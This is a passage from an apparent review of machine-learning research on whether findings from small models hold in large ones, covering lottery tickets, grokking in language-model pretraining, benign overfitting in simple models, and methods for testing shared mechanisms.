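| Network | Full network | Ticket | Same mask, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
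| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| VGG-16 with warm-up | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

Tickets matched the full network only where they were stable. The unpruned ResNet-50 became stable about 20% of the way through training, so Frankle and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training rather than from the very start. The tickets then reached the full network's accuracy, even on ImageNet. The original claim about random starting weights failed in these larger networks, but a revised claim about weights from early in training was supported. Stability may still be a sign of some other change, because resetting to a later point also gives the ticket weights that have already learned something.

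Later results narrow the claim further. *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture* (Brix, Bahar and Ney, 2020) removed up to 85% of a translation model's weights with about the same results as ordinary pruning. It also found that the sign of each starting weight mattered more than its exact value. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) attributes much of the controversy to differences in the quality of training recipes.

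*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a pretrained language model may not need any particular subnetwork. In reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models, the researchers trained a random 1% of the parameters and froze the rest. Nearly all of the 20 random subsets did at least as well as training every parameter, although any two subsets shared almost no parameters. The frozen parameters still contribute to the output, so this result does not contradict the claim about networks with most of their weights deleted.

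The lottery ticket hypothesis has had little direct practical use, because finding a ticket requires training the full network first. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote Jonathan Frankle saying in 2023 that people should no longer treat lottery tickets as a research area, though the paper still had lessons for how to do science. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that the hypothesis was valuable for what it taught researchers about sparsity and efficient training, and they want such studies to aim for broader results of this kind.

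### Delayed generalization in language-model training

The practical objection to studying grokking would be much weaker if grokking also occurred when developers train ordinary language models. But these models see most of their training text only once, so they don't have a small training set to fit long before they generalize.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten snapshots of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low. They then grouped texts by when this happened and benchmark questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, and paired text groups with question groups of similar content. In these pairs, benchmark accuracy rose sharply some time after the training loss levelled off, which they called *local grokking*. They also state that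 the original effect, in which most data is memorized together and most test examples improve together later, cannot be found in language-model pretraining.

The sharp rises in accuracy are weak evidence, because grouping questions by when their answers became correct guarantees that each group's accuracy will rise at about that time. The model may also reach a low loss on a text before reading it, and so without having memorized it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the benchmark tests required fine-tuning each snapshot first, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone.

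Muckatira and colleagues ran a more controlled test on models with 35 to 130 million parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", and checked whether the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. They split the pairs by whether the key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. In the main experiment, with 60 million parameters and 2,000 training steps, accuracy generally reached 80% sooner on pairs whose key phrase appeared in the training text, by 100 to 900 steps. A continuous score, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences, mostly improved over the same period.

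They compared this lag with those from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes and found it significant in at least two seeds for five of six grammatical patterns. The six came from 67 candidates, most of which the models had learned too early or not well enough to measure a delay. The random splits rule out group size as the cause, but not the difficulty of the phrases. Phrases that appear on the web probably contain more common words, which a model may learn sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. Inserting randomly chosen phrases into the training text would separate the effect of seeing a phrase from the effect of its difficulty.

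Even if exposure does cause the lag, the lag is much milder than grokking. The models were never trained on the grammatical rule as a separate task, and they did not have a long period of near-perfect training accuracy while failing on new examples.

Small-scale evidence also suggests that grokking may become rarer as tasks grow. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used measurements of how quickly networks memorize and generalize to predict which model sizes would grok in modular arithmetic. As predicted, the range of sizes that consistently grokked became narrower as the modulus increased. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes tested showed delayed generalization in all ten seeds. This evidence covers only one family of tasks, but it supports the critics' view that the original effect is unlikely to appear in ordinary training.

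### Puzzles that are not special to deep networks

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects to treating some of these puzzles as mysteries of deep learning. Linear models also show double descent and *benign overfitting*, in which a model that can fit random labels exactly still generalizes well on real data. Wilson reproduced benign overfitting with a degree-150 polynomial and, on CIFAR-10 images, with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model.

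The polynomial works because it penalizes complicated terms more heavily:

loss = error on the training data + Σ_j γ^j w_j²

Here w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 on x adds 2 to the loss, but a coefficient of 1 on x¹⁰ adds 1,024. If the data lie on a straight line, the model therefore fits a line, and it uses higher powers only when the data require them. Wilson calls this a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others.

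An old type of theorem explains why such a preference can be enough. For n independent training examples and an error rate between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the number of bits in the shortest description of the trained model, given its architecture. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.08 for a model that compresses to 1,000 bits and 0.26 for one that needs 10,000. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if training finds a solution that compresses well.

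Wilson's argument weakens the claim that these puzzles reveal something unique about neural networks, but it strengthens the case for studying them in small models. If a puzzle does not depend on depth, it is better to look for its cause in a linear model or a polynomial, because the mathematics is often exact and there are fewer parts to ablate. Under the theorem, a compressible solution can generalize, but experiments are still needed to identify which part of a training recipe makes a network find one.

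The argument also has limits, as Wilson acknowledges, because deep networks are distinctive in learning their own features, in their broad success at in-context learning, and in *mode connectivity*, the existence of low-error paths between separately trained solutions. A model with fixed features can't show how a network learns features, so a toy reproduction of a puzzle about feature learning needs a model that learns its own.

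### The same behaviour for a different reason

A small model may reproduce a behaviour through a mechanism that plays no part in the large one. Similar curves are weak evidence of a shared cause, since many mechanisms can produce a peak, a delay or a sudden rise. Three other kinds of evidence are better for telling whether the two models share a cause.

| Evidence | What a shared cause predicts | How it can mislead |
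|---|---|---|
| Internal signs | The same internal quantities change in both models, in the same order, before the behaviour appears | The sign may be a late symptom of several different causes |
| Responses to interventions | The same changes strengthen, weaken or fail to affect the behaviour in both | A remedy may block a late step that several causes share |
| Advance predictions | A number or threshold from small models holds in a larger one | Rival explanations may make the same prediction |

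Qk-layernorm limits attention logits regardless of why they grow, so it can work in both a small model and a large one even if the causes differ. Researchers therefore learn more by testing interventions at several points in the proposed chain of causes, including some that should make the behaviour worse and some that should do nothing. If the two models respond alike to all of these, they are much more likely to share a mechanism than if they only respond to the same remedy.

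A successful test is weaker evidence of a shared cause if it would probably have succeeded anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the small and large models share a cause, and that a shared cause would make some prediction come true 90% of the time. If the prediction would also come true 80% of the time without a shared cause, its success raises the probability of a shared cause only to 53%. If it would come true just 10% of the time without one, its success raises the probability to 90%. A numerical prediction made before the large experiment, such as the one Wortsman and colleagues made about attention logits, is therefore stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards.

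Ablations in the small model can also miss a condition that always holds there. The MNIST network in the lottery ticket experiments was stable from its first step, so experiments on that network alone were unlikely to show that stability mattered. Before moving to a larger model, researchers can list how it differs from the small one and vary those factors in the small model. Testing several intermediate sizes also helps, because it shows where an explanation stops working and leaves fewer differences to search through.

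When an explanation from a small model does not hold in a large one, the internal measurements help to interpret the failure. If the large model has the proposed cause but not the behaviour, something else may be suppressing the behaviour, and removing that factor should restore it. If the large model shows the behaviour without the proposed cause, the behaviour has another cause there, although the explanation may still be right about the small model.
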